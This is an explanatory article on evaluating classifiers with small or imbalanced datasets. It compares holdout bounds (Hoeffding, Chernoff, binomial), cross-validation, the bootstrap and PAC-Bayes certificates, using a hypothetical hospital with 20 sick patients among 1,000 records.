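# Holdout sets on small or imbalanced data: what they guarantee, what they cost, and the alternatives

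## One small dataset for both training and testing

A holdout set is a group of labelled examples that the builder of a statistical model keeps out of training and uses only to test the finished model. A labelled example comes with its right answer, such as a patient's measurements together with the diagnosis doctors eventually made. A classifier is a model that takes the measurements and returns a class, such as "sick" or "healthy". Training means fitting the classifier to labelled examples in the hope that it will also classify new cases correctly. With a million examples, setting some aside barely affects training. With a thousand, or with a disease that only a handful of the thousand have, losing the held-out patients from training matters much more, and statisticians have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether a holdout set is worth that loss.

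### True error and observed error

A hospital using a classifier wants to know how often it will be wrong on future patients. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the true error. If D is the probability distribution that generates pairs of measurements x and diagnosis y, the true error of a classifier c is the probability that c(x) ≠ y for a pair (x, y) drawn from D. (Other authors call it "risk", "error rate" or "generalisation error".) Because D is unknown, we can only measure the observed error, which is the share of the examples in hand that the classifier gets wrong. Langford gives the example of a weather classifier that always predicts "no rain". It might be wrong on 38 days out of 100 while its true error is 50%.

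Inferring the true error from the observed error requires assuming that the examples are independent and all come from the same source D. Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, remarks that authors typically leave this assumption unstated. Langford calls it the only unverifiable assumption in the theory and says the strength of every result rests on it. With patients it can fail in ordinary ways. Two scans of the same person are not independent, and a clinic that changes its referral policy halfway through data collection has in effect sampled two sources. The true error also applies only to D, so a model's true error on one hospital's patients does not determine its error at another hospital, however carefully the first hospital ran its test. For this reason, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to describing the two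 halves of a randomly split dataset as "independent" datasets, since both halves have the same origin even though no patient appears in both.

### Why the error on training data is too low

Training a model on the whole dataset and then counting its mistakes on the same data doesn't show how well it will do on new cases. *Generalization in Classification*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example. A program that stores every training example and looks up the answer makes no mistakes on its training data, but it can do no better than guess on a new patient.

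Ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem. If a thousand classifiers each flip a coin to classify the same ten patients, the best will almost certainly get nine or ten right, although every classifier's true error is 50%. Training similarly searches through far more than a thousand candidates for a model that does well on particular patients. The model it finds does well partly because of real patterns and partly because of luck with those patients, and only the patterns carry over to new patients.

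Collins and colleagues measured how much testing a model on its own training data inflates its score. They used CRASH-2, a clinical trial of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. On 500 resampled datasets at sizes from 200 to 10,000, they fitted models that predict death from four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten columns of noise, then scored each model on the same patients. The score was the c statistic, which is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients no better than chance and 1 for a model that ranks everyone who died above everyone who lived. A model fitted to the whole trial scored 0.815. On the small samples, scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were much too high on average. The excess shrank as the samples grew and almost disappeared at the largest sizes.

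A holdout set removes the luck, because its patients had no part in the search. Testing a finished classifier on each holdout patient is like tossing a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability equal to the true error. This no longer holds if the researcher looks at the test result, adjusts the model and tests again on the same patients, because the holdout set has then become part of the search. *Split-Sample Model Validation* (Harrell, 2017) describes a cruder version, in which researchers who dislike their test result ask for a new split and sometimes publish the result of, say, the third split without mentioning the earlier ones.

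### Estimates and certificates

The error observed on a holdout set is an unbiased estimate of the true error, meaning that its average over all the holdout sets one might have drawn equals the true error. The estimate from any single holdout set can still be far off. Steyerberg's *Validation in prediction research* discusses a study that trained a model to predict relapse on 44 leukaemia patients and tested it on 10. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model had placed exactly those three in its high-risk group. But a mediocre model can also get a perfect score on a test that small. In Steyerberg's simulations of tests of that size, a model with a true c statistic of only 0.7 separated the patients perfectly 6% of the time, and a good model, with a true value of 0.9, did so 35% of the time.

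A certificate is a number computed from the data that is at least as large as the true error with probability at least 1 − δ. The researcher chooses the failure probability δ, often 0.05, before seeing the data. Suppose a classifier makes 20 mistakes on 200 holdout patients, for an estimated error of 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent quantities, adds about 8.7 percentage points of slack to give a certificate of 18.7%. The estimate is the better guess at the true error, and the certificate is the figure to use when an upper limit is needed. A certificate of 100% is always correct but useless, so the better method is the one that adds less slack for the same δ.

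The phrase "with probability 1 − δ" refers to the random draw of the data. Suppose the hospital tested the same finished model many times, each time on 200 new patients from the same source. If the model's true error were 10%, it would stay at 10% throughout, but the number of mistakes would mostly fall between 12 and 28, and the certificate would rise and fall with it. With δ = 0.05, the certificate would be at or above the true error in at least 95% of the repetitions over the long run. In the others, the 200 patients would happen to include too few of the kind the model gets wrong, and the certificate would be too low. The real hospital runs the test once and cannot tell whether its certificate is too low. Sicilia, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging*, note in a footnote that such guarantees hold with high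 probability before anyone has observed the data, and that they need the same care as confidence intervals. So δ = 0.05 does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being good, or that it is right about 95% of patients.

Some certificates are computed from the training data itself, so a new draw of the data would change both the model and the certificate. The guarantee is that in at least 95% of draws, the certificate is at least as high as the true error of the model trained on that draw.

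### A thousand patients, twenty of them sick

Suppose that a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a rare disease, and wants a classifier that detects it. The usual approach is a stratified split, which holds out 20% of the patients at random while keeping the class proportions the same in both parts. That leaves 800 patients for training, 16 of them sick, and 200 for testing, 4 of them sick. Without stratification, the number of sick patients in the holdout set would vary by chance, and about one random split in ninety would put none there. Stratified splits are also common on smaller datasets. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support System* describes a 2026 system for managing musculoskeletal pain that used a stratified split of 487 patient records, with 390 for training and 97 for testing.

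The true error is a poor guide in this example. A classifier that declares everybody healthy is wrong about only 2% of patients, but it misses every case of the disease. *Large registries, rare outcomes and neutral/inconclusive machine learning results*, a 2026 article on surgical data, warns against judging models by accuracy alone when the outcome is rare. The rare-class error matters more here. It is the true error among members of the rare class only, which in this example is the probability that the classifier misses a new patient who has the disease. The rare-class error of the classifier that declares everybody healthy is 100%.

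The holdout set has only 4 sick patients, so the observed share of missed cases can take just five values (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%). Misclassifying one sick patient raises that share by 25 points but raises the overall observed error by only half a point. A classifier that misses half of all sick patients will still catch all 4 in the holdout set one time in sixteen, and one that misses a quarter will catch all 4 nearly one time in three.

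The hospital cannot fix this by moving patients between the training and test sets. A larger test set tightens the certificate and a larger training set improves the model, but both come from the same thousand records. The Hoeffding slack is about 12.2 points with 100 holdout patients, 8.7 with 200 and 6.1 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many patients. A 400-patient holdout set would still contain only 8 sick patients and would leave 12 for training. Langford, who recommends holdout testing, calls the need for otherwise unused examples its "one serious drawback", and *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes the conflict in much the same terms two decades later. Sicilia and colleagues add that access to the entire dataset is especially useful when a disease is rare.

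### Three views of what to do

The usual advice is still to split the data. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, calls for a strictly independent test set. It gives a typical split of about 70% for training, 20% for tuning the model's settings and 10% for the final test, though it notes that the best proportions vary with the size of the dataset. Splitting the hospital's records this way would leave two sick patients in the final test.

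Langford gives the best theoretical case for a holdout set. He argues that researchers should switch to reporting a bound computed from fresh test examples, because it assumes only that the examples are independent and come from one source, and because it is essentially as tight as possible for a fixed classifier. Most of his tutorial, though, covers bounds computed from training data.

The leading view among medical statisticians is that nobody should randomly split a small dataset. Steyerberg wants the practice abolished, and Harrell writes that data are "too precious" to leave out of model development. Both recommend training the final model on every patient and estimating its performance by resampling, which means repeatedly splitting or redrawing the same dataset, refitting the model each time and measuring how well the refitted models perform. Cross-validation and the bootstrap are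 the two standard forms. Harrell grants that a holdout set has one advantage, which is that the test is guaranteed to be unbiased if another researcher keeps the data. Collins and colleagues make an exception for models that take too much computation to refit many times, provided the data are plentiful.

The third camp, which includes María Pérez-Ortiz, John Shawe-Taylor and their co-authors, wants to train a model on all the data and still certify it. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) defines a method as self-certified if it uses all the available data to produce both a predictor and a reasonably tight certificate for unseen data. The certificate is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a randomised model and gets looser the further training moves the model from a reference distribution. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees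 for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses bounds of this family to certify language models that screen the output of other AI systems for safety, where labelled examples are also scarce.

These camps disagree on three questions. The first is how much worse a model gets when a tenth or a fifth of a small dataset goes into a holdout set; if the loss is trivial, most of the disagreement doesn't matter. The second is whether rare classes suffer more than the average figures suggest, as one would expect with four sick patients in the holdout set. The third is which certificate is tighter on small data. This is mostly a comparison between the holdout bound and the PAC-Bayes bound, since resampling normally gives an estimate and, according to Langford, theorists had only weak general guarantees for some variants of cross-validation. The published answers to this third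 question conflict. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) reports clearly tighter certificates without a holdout set on its smallest datasets, and acknowledges that this disagrees with earlier work by Andrew Foong and colleagues, who found that PAC-Bayes bounds could at most match holdout bounds.

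## The case for a holdout set: the Hoeffding bound and its sharper forms

Langford describes a holdout test as an exchange between a learner, who has built a classifier, and a verifier, who needs convincing that it works. The learner commits to one classifier, and the verifier then draws fresh labelled examples, counts the classifier's mistakes on them and computes a certificate. The only rule is that the learner must commit without any knowledge of the test examples.

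Under that rule, the verifier needs only the classifier's answers from the learner. The learner can keep the classifier's complexity, training method and training set size secret. None of these changes the calculation, because the number of mistakes on fresh patients depends only on the true error. A certificate computed from training data is harder for an outsider to check, since it holds only if the learner made certain choices before looking at the data.

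A holdout bound applies to the population the holdout examples came from, even if the training data came from a different one. A hospital that buys a classifier trained abroad can therefore test it on 200 of its own patients and get a valid bound on the classifier's error for its patient population. The seller's training data, however much there is, could only support a bound for patients abroad.

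Langford notes that for some pairs of learning algorithm and problem, adding the test examples to the training set would cut the true error from 50% to 0. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how much accuracy ordinary models lose on ordinary data when test examples are held out of training.

### Deriving Hoeffding's inequality

Let R be the classifier's true error and R̂ its observed error on m holdout examples. A certificate fails when the holdout set happens to be easy, so that R̂ is well below R. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that R̂ is at least ε below R.

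Let Z be 1 on an example that the classifier gets wrong and 0 on one that it gets right. Then m(R − R̂) is the sum of R − Z over the m examples. The proof works with the exponential of this sum because the exponential turns the sum into a product. For any λ > 0, the shortfall R − R̂ is at least ε exactly when exp(λm(R − R̂)) is at least exp(λmε), so the two events have the same probability.

Markov's inequality comes next. It limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large: the probability that it reaches a value a is at most its average divided by a. (If the average income in a town is 30,000, at most a tenth of the residents can earn 300,000 or more.) With E for the average over random draws of the holdout set, this gives

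P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ E[exp(λm(R − R̂))] / exp(λmε).

The examples are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The numerator is therefore E[exp(λ(R − Z))], the average for a single example, raised to the power m.

Hoeffding bounded that single-example average using only the facts that R − Z averages zero and always lies in an interval of length 1. Together they imply E[exp(λ(R − Z))] ≤ exp(λ²/8). The exponent is λ²/2 times 1/4, the largest variance possible for a quantity confined to an interval of length 1. The variance reaches 1/4 when the quantity is at each end of the interval half of the time.

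Putting the pieces together gives a limit of exp(mλ²/8 − λmε). Since λ was arbitrary, we can pick the value that makes this smallest, which is λ = 4ε, and the result is Hoeffding's inequality:

P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²).

Turning this into a certificate means setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

The square root is the slack. It depends on the number of holdout examples and on δ, and on nothing else.

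A researcher who also wants a lower limit on the true error can run the same proof for unlucky holdout sets, where R̂ comes out too high. The two limits then share the failure probability, δ/2 each, and the slack on either side becomes √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). By this formula Langford's weather classifier, which was wrong on 38 days out of 100, has a true error between 26% and 50% at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.05 the slack, in percentage points, is:

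| Holdout examples | Upper limit only | Upper and lower limits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 13.6 |
| 200 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Because m is under a square root, reducing the slack to 1 point takes about 15,000 examples. The slack is much less sensitive to δ, which enters only through a logarithm. Cutting the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the slack on 200 examples from 8.7 points to 13.1.

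### Sharper bounds for counted mistakes

Hoeffding's inequality is a rather loose baseline because its proof allows for the largest possible variance, and good classifiers have much less. Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, points out that the number of mistakes on m test examples follows a binomial distribution, so the observed error has a standard deviation of √(R(1 − R)/m), where R is the true error. On 200 patients, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points for a classifier with a true error of 50% and 1.0 point for one with a true error of 2%, while the Hoeffding slack is 8.7 points for both.

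The loss happens at one step of the proof, where exp(λ²/8) replaces the true single-example average. When each example is simply right or wrong, nobody needs to replace it, since the average of exp(−λZ) is exactly R·exp(−λ) + 1 − R. Langford's proof of the Chernoff bound keeps this exact value and then chooses the best λ. The result is

P(R̂ ≤ q) ≤ exp(−m · kl(q‖R)) for any q below R,

where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). This function measures how far apart two error rates are. It is zero when q = p, and it grows much faster near 0 and 1 than it does around one half. The certificate is the largest p for which kl(R̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m. There is no neat formula for that p, but a computer finds it at once by trial. Because kl(q‖p) is never smaller than 2(p − q)², the Chernoff certificate is never worse than Hoeffding's.

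The binomial tail bound drops inequalities altogether. If a classifier's true error is p, the probability that it makes k or fewer mistakes on m examples is

Σ (m choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m−j), summed over j from 0 to k.

Suppose the classifier made k mistakes on the holdout set. The certificate is the largest true error p for which the probability of k or fewer mistakes is at least δ. With δ = 0.05, a result this good would have had less than a 5% chance under any larger true error. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, before Hoeffding's inequality, but it became convenient only with computers.

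The case of no mistakes can be worked by hand. A classifier with true error p gets all 200 patients right with probability (1 − p)^200, which falls to 0.05 at p = 1.49%, so the certificate is 1.5%. (A handy approximation is ln(1/δ)/m, or about 3/m at δ = 0.05.) Hoeffding's certificate for the same perfect record is 8.7%. The following certificates are all for 200 holdout patients at δ = 0.05:

| Mistakes in 200 | Observed error | Binomial tail | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
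|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 10% | 14.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |

The gap between the two bounds is widest for the most accurate classifiers. With four mistakes, the binomial tail bound adds 2.5 points to the observed error, and Hoeffding's bound would need a holdout set of about 2,400 patients to add the same amount. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the holdout set, certifying a true error of at most 1% takes 299 test patients under the binomial tail bound and nearly 15,000 under Hoeffding's. Anyone who compares a holdout bound with a rival on small data should therefore use the binomial version, because Hoeffding's would unfairly favor the rival.

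A classifier that labels every patient healthy would also make four mistakes on the hospital's stratified holdout set and have the same 4.5% error bound, so the error rate on the rare class needs its own bound.

When a classifier's true error is large enough, the binomial tail bound fails in about a fraction δ of draws, with a small difference because mistakes are counted in whole numbers. It fails less often for a very good classifier. With 200 patients, the bound cannot fail if the true error is below 1.49%, because the bound is 1.49% even when the classifier makes no mistakes.

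Many researchers use neither bound and instead report the observed error plus or minus two standard deviations, estimating the standard deviation from the same test results and treating the errors as if they followed a bell curve. Langford tried this on decision trees trained on a collection of public datasets and found intervals that ran below 0 or above 1. The more serious problem is that the intervals can be too optimistic. A classifier that makes no mistakes has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the rule puts its true error at exactly 0%, however small the test set. With four mistakes in 200, the rule gives an upper limit of 4.0%, while the binomial tail bound at the same nominal failure probability (0.025) gives 5.0%. Hsu's version of the approximation avoids the worst of this by keeping the unknown true error in the formula for the standard deviation and solving a quadratic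 equation for it. With no mistakes on 200 patients, it gives an upper limit of 2.0%, close to the exact 1.8%, though it still relies on m being large.

### Scores between 0 and 1

The binomial tail bound applies only when each test example is scored as right or wrong. A model that outlines tumours on scans usually gets a Dice score instead, which is twice the area marked by both the model and the doctor, divided by the sum of the areas each one marked. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Hoeffding's bound also covers Dice scores, because its proof requires only that the values be independent and lie between 0 and 1.

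Suppose a model averages a Dice score of 0.90 on 200 patients with one scan each, so its average loss, one minus the score, is 0.10. Hoeffding's bound guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.187, or an expected Dice score of at least 0.813. Langford notes that the Chernoff form also holds for scores between 0 and 1, and it raises the guaranteed score to 0.840. Both bounds are conservative because they must hold even if every score is 0 or 1. Real Dice scores often cluster much more tightly, and empirical Bernstein bounds, which use the observed spread, can give a stronger guarantee when there are enough scans.

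The same method keeps the guarantee valid when a patient contributes several examples. A holdout set might contain 200 scans, four from each of 50 patients. In the worst case, the classifier gets all four of a patient's scans right or all four wrong. But the share of each patient's scans it gets wrong is a single score between 0 and 1, and the patients are independent. Hoeffding's bound therefore applies with m = 50, which gives a slack of 17.3 points. Treating the 200 scans as independent would give half that slack, which is too small.

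### Choosing among several models

A hospital that trains 20 models, tests them all on its 200 holdout patients and keeps the best is choosing its model after seeing the test results. If each of the 20 certificates had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was wrong.

If the list of k models was settled in advance, the repair is to give each model a failure probability of δ/k. The chance that any of the k certificates fails is then at most δ, so the hospital can pick whichever model it likes. In Hoeffding's formula, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ). For 20 models and 200 patients, the slack rises from 8.7 points to 12.2, the same as for a single model tested on 100 patients. The binomial tail bound also works with δ/k in place of δ.

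The more common remedy is to split the held-out patients again, choosing the model on one part and testing only the winner on the other. With 100 patients for choosing and 100 for testing, the Hoeffding slack is also 12.2 points, so at δ = 0.05 the two approaches tie at 20 models. A hospital comparing fewer models gets a smaller slack by choosing and testing on all 200 patients and correcting for the number of models compared. With more than 20 models, a separate final test gives the smaller slack. Either way, the guarantee covers the model that the hospital tested, not a version refitted afterwards on all 1,000 patients.

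*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much it matters in practice if researchers skip the correction. The researchers trained 36,000 models, using eight model designs on each of five benchmarks. In each run they drew a new random split of the data, trained a design under 30 randomly chosen settings, and picked the best setting twice, once by its score on a separate tuning set and once by its score on the test set. The difference between the two chosen settings' test scores is the inflation that comes from tuning on the test set.

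On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, tuning on the test set inflated accuracy by an average of only 0.1 to 0.2 points. On RTE, a language task with 2,767 examples, the average inflation ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 points. In 35 of the 40 pairs of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When all the designs were tuned on the test set, only two neighbouring pairs in the rankings swapped places, each on a different benchmark.

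These results are reassuring for people who run leaderboards, since they care mostly about which model comes first. A hospital cares about the error rate itself, and the inflation always makes a model look better than it is and was largest on the smallest dataset. Correcting for 30 models on a 200-patient holdout set adds 4 points to the Hoeffding slack. The correction is probably larger than the real inflation in most cases, but it comes with a guarantee.

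### Adaptive reuse

Fregonara and colleagues drew their 30 settings at random rather than using earlier test results to choose them. They warn that manual tuning, in which a researcher looks at one result before choosing the next experiment, could overfit more. Counting the models does not correct for this kind of reuse, because the researcher did not fix the list of models in advance and would have built different ones if the holdout results had been different.

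Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a label chosen by a fair coin. Every classifier therefore has a true accuracy of 50% on this data. An analyst keeps a column only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in the training and holdout sets and is large enough in both. About one column in twenty passes by chance. The analyst then predicts the label by a vote of 500 of the surviving columns.

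The analyst confirmed every finding on held-out data, yet the resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set when its true error is 50%. With 10,000 examples the Hoeffding slack is 1.2 points, so naively applying the bound would put the true error at no more than about 38%. Each column that passed had a small accidental correlation with the holdout labels, and the vote combined 500 of these correlations.

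Dwork and colleagues also show how to account for such reuse by counting the information the analyst gets from the holdout set. If the analyst received b yes-or-no answers, they can have led to at most 2^b different final models, so one can replace 1/δ by 2^b/δ. Suppose the hospital checks ten times whether a new version of its model beats a fixed target on the 200 holdout patients, and adjusts the model after each answer. The slack on the final model rises from 8.7 points to 15.8. In the experiment with the random columns, the analyst received 10,000 answers, one per column, and the same formula gives a slack of 59 points. The certificate would then be about 96%, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

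Their other remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares the model's training and holdout scores. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the analyst receives the holdout score with random noise added. This stopped the overfitting in the random-column experiment, but it helps little with small data. With the constants in their theorem, guaranteeing answers to within 10 points at δ = 0.05 takes about 670,000 holdout examples, even for a single question. They do not intend the constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings, but 200 patients are still far too few for a guarantee.

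In practice, reusing a holdout set has mostly done less damage than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting from ordinary leaderboard use. One explanation, due to Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is that developers mostly react only when a model clearly beats the previous best, so very little information about the test set leaks. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses a related proposal by Arora and Zhang, who estimate overfitting from how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If such an expert could rebuild the model from a short description, the model cannot contain much information from the test examples.

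Allouah and Duchi show where this protection weakens. When developers see a single overall score, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of k, the number of models submitted. When they see scores on many criteria and can weigh them as they like, more submissions count as a new best, so more information leaks, and in the worst case the test set must grow with √k. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, feedback on separate tasks inflated the leading score by an average of 8.4 points, against 4.1 points when the attacker saw only one overall score (both figures are 90th percentiles over repeated trials). The attacks used thousands of submissions, far more than a hospital would make, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. But medical models are judged on many criteria, such as missed cases, false alarms and results by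 age group, and a test set of 200 patients leaves much less room for leakage than a large benchmark.

### New patients and new hospitals

None of these guarantees holds if the source of the patients changes, however much data supports it. Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy on the new sets fell by 3 to 15% for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% for ImageNet. They attribute most of the drop to shifts in the data and little of it to reuse of the old test sets. The Hoeffding slack for the original CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images, is 1.2 points. Accuracy may fall further at a hospital with different scanners, referral habits and patients, because the new image sets were collected to match the originals.

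A certificate computed from training data has the same weakness, which only new data can fix. A holdout test can partly avoid it, because the test patients can come from the new source. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, says that test data should in general come from different clinical sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also wants developers to keep the test data sequestered from the people building the model, write down the analysis plan before the test, and not adjust the model in light of the results. The guidance is still a non-binding draft, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

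The draft's statistical advice closely matches the holdout bound. The FDA generally does not accept a point estimate alone as the primary analysis, and expects 95% two-sided confidence intervals that developers can compare with a performance goal set beforehand. The upper end of such an interval bounds the true error with a failure probability of 0.025, so four mistakes in 200 would give a bound of 5.0%, compared with 4.5% at δ = 0.05. The agency also warns that ignoring the correlation between several measurements of one patient makes the interval too narrow. Even with testing at three sites, the bound covers only patients like those at the three sites, in the proportions tested, and three hospitals are a very small sample from which to generalize to others.

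Reporting standards for medical research require less. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Its glossary defines evaluation data as data kept separate from everything used to train, tune or select the model, with no patient in both groups, and representative of the people on whom doctors will use the model. A random split can meet the separation requirement, but the glossary classes it as "internal validation", along with cross-validation and the bootstrap, because all three test the model on the same population it was developed on.

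For the hospital with 1,000 records, this weakens one common reason for holding out 200 of them. If the classifier will be sold as a medical device, its developers will normally need test patients from other hospitals anyway. Those patients can provide the certificate, which then covers a wider population than the hospital's own, and all 1,000 records can go into training. The random holdout set is useful mainly when the hospital plans to use the classifier only on its own patients, or when no outside data exist.

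## The case for resampling: cross-validation and the bootstrap

Even a hospital with no outside data doesn't have to hold out 200 of its 1,000 patients. Harrell and Steyerberg advise training on all 1,000 records and evaluating the model by resampling. They object that a single random split leaves fewer patients to train the model and only a few to test it. The test result also depends on the luck of the split. Harrell considers splitting unstable below about 20,000 patients, because splitting again and training a new model would probably give a clearly different result.

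### Cross-validation

In ten-fold cross-validation, the hospital divides its 1,000 patients at random into ten groups of 100, called folds. It sets one fold aside, trains a model on the other 900 patients and counts the model's mistakes on the 100. It repeats this for each fold, training a new model from scratch each time, so each patient is tested once, by a model trained without that patient. The estimated error rate is the total number of mistakes divided by 1,000. The hospital then discards the ten models and trains a final model on all 1,000 patients.

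Each round has to repeat every modelling step that used the data, including choosing the measurements that go into the model. If the hospital chose the measurements once, using data from all the patients, each model would be tested on patients whose data had helped to build it.

The gain is largest for the rare class. All 20 sick patients serve as test cases, compared with 4 in the stratified holdout set, so one missed case moves the observed share of missed cases by 5 percentage points instead of 25. Common choices for the number of folds, k, are five and ten. At the extreme, leave-one-out cross-validation would train 1,000 models here, each on 999 patients.

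### The optimism-corrected bootstrap

The bootstrap starts from the score that a model gets on its own training data, which is too high, and estimates how much to subtract. Austin and Steyerberg, in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, describe the steps:

1. Train a model on all 1,000 patients and score it on the same patients. Suppose the c statistic is 0.85.
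2. Draw 1,000 patients at random from the dataset with replacement. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Train a new model on this bootstrap sample, repeating every modelling step.
4. Score the new model on the bootstrap sample and on the original 1,000 patients. If the scores are 0.87 and 0.81, the optimism is 0.06.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 100 times and average the optimism. If the average is 0.06, the corrected score is 0.85 − 0.06 = 0.79.

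The method treats the original dataset as a stand-in for the whole population. A bootstrap sample relates to the dataset roughly as the dataset relates to all future patients, so the drop in score between the bootstrap sample and the dataset should be similar to the drop between the dataset and future patients. The measured drop can be too small, because about 63% of the patients in the original dataset were also used to fit each bootstrap model. The method also requires modelling steps that a computer can repeat. If a statistician looked at a graph and decided by eye to treat age as a curve, no program can easily redo that decision 100 times.

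### The simulations

Two simulation studies support the statisticians' advice. Both describe the size of a dataset by its events per variable, which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of predictors in the model. (If more than half had the outcome, the patients without it are counted instead.)

In *Internal validation of predictive models*, Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001) drew random samples of 572 to 9,165 patients from GUSTO-I, a dataset of 40,830 heart-attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression (the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) with eight predictors to each sample, which gave 5 to 80 deaths per predictor. They then measured each model's actual performance on the patients outside its sample. Split-sample estimates were too pessimistic and varied widely. Ten-fold cross-validation had low bias and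 low variability but did not suit every performance measure. The bootstrap gave stable estimates with low bias.

Austin and Steyerberg ran a similar study with 16,237 heart-failure patients from Ontario, 32% of whom died within a year. They drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, from 5 to 100 events per variable (157 to 3,135 patients). For each sample, they scored a ten-predictor logistic regression in three ways: on its own training data, by the bootstrap, and by training on a random half and testing on the other. They took the model's score on the patients outside the sample as its true score.

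At 10 events per variable (about 313 patients), the c statistic averaged 0.763 on the training data, compared with a true value of 0.725. The bootstrap estimate was off by only about 0.004. The split-sample estimate was too low by 0.034 at 5 events per variable and by 0.009 at 20. It also had the largest mean squared error of the three methods, larger even than that of the uncorrected training score.

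The split-sample estimate is too low for the model trained on all the data, but it is a fair estimate for the model trained on half, which performs worse. When Austin and Steyerberg plotted the split-sample results against half the actual sample size, the curves for bias and variability nearly matched the bootstrap's. They conclude that splitting has the same effect as shrinking the dataset by the share withheld. They tested only equal halves, though, and the rule probably understates the loss from an 80/20 split, where the score's variability depends mostly on the small test set.

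Neither study covers a dataset like the hospital's, which has 20 sick patients and ten predictors. That is 2 events per variable, less than half the smallest value in either study. Austin and Steyerberg had to drop liver cirrhosis from their model because only 120 patients had it and some samples contained none. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* covers settings with as few as 3 events per variable and averages results across 2,000 simulations. In small samples, methods that select their own predictors sometimes discarded all of them. The averages leave those runs out, so they describe only runs that produced a usable model.

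In the simulations behind Steyerberg's 2018 call to end random splitting, estimates of a true c statistic of 0.8 ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 when the test set had 100 events, and from 0.78 to 0.82 when it had 500. At the hospital's 2% disease rate, a test set with 100 sick patients would require holding out 5,000 people. He considers splitting harmless but unnecessary in very large datasets, because a model with fewer than 100 predictors and more than 100,000 events has almost no optimism.

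Steyerberg also describes a case in which a small holdout set failed to prevent exaggeration. MammaPrint, a 70-gene test for breast cancer, was developed on 78 patients and validated on 19, and the first paper on it reported a relative risk of 18. The relative risk was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a trial with 6,693. Resampling would not have made a test developed on 78 patients reliable either, and Steyerberg considers studies of that size exploratory whatever the method.

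### Repeating the folds

Harrell says that matching the bootstrap takes about 100 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, each with newly drawn folds. The repeats average out the effect of random fold assignment, but they require 1,000 model fits, compared with a hundred or a few hundred for the bootstrap.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) gives an exact formula that separates the luck of the fold split from the luck of which patients the hospital happened to see. Repeating cross-validation reduces only the first, so the estimate still rests on the same 20 sick patients. K-fold cross-validation already removes most of the fold luck because it tests every patient equally often, unlike methods that draw a new random test set each time. O'Connell and Speiser find that, under certain conditions on the model, it is better to use a fixed number of fits on one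 run with as many folds as possible. For 1,000 patients, Harrell's 1,000 fits would be enough for a full leave-one-out run.

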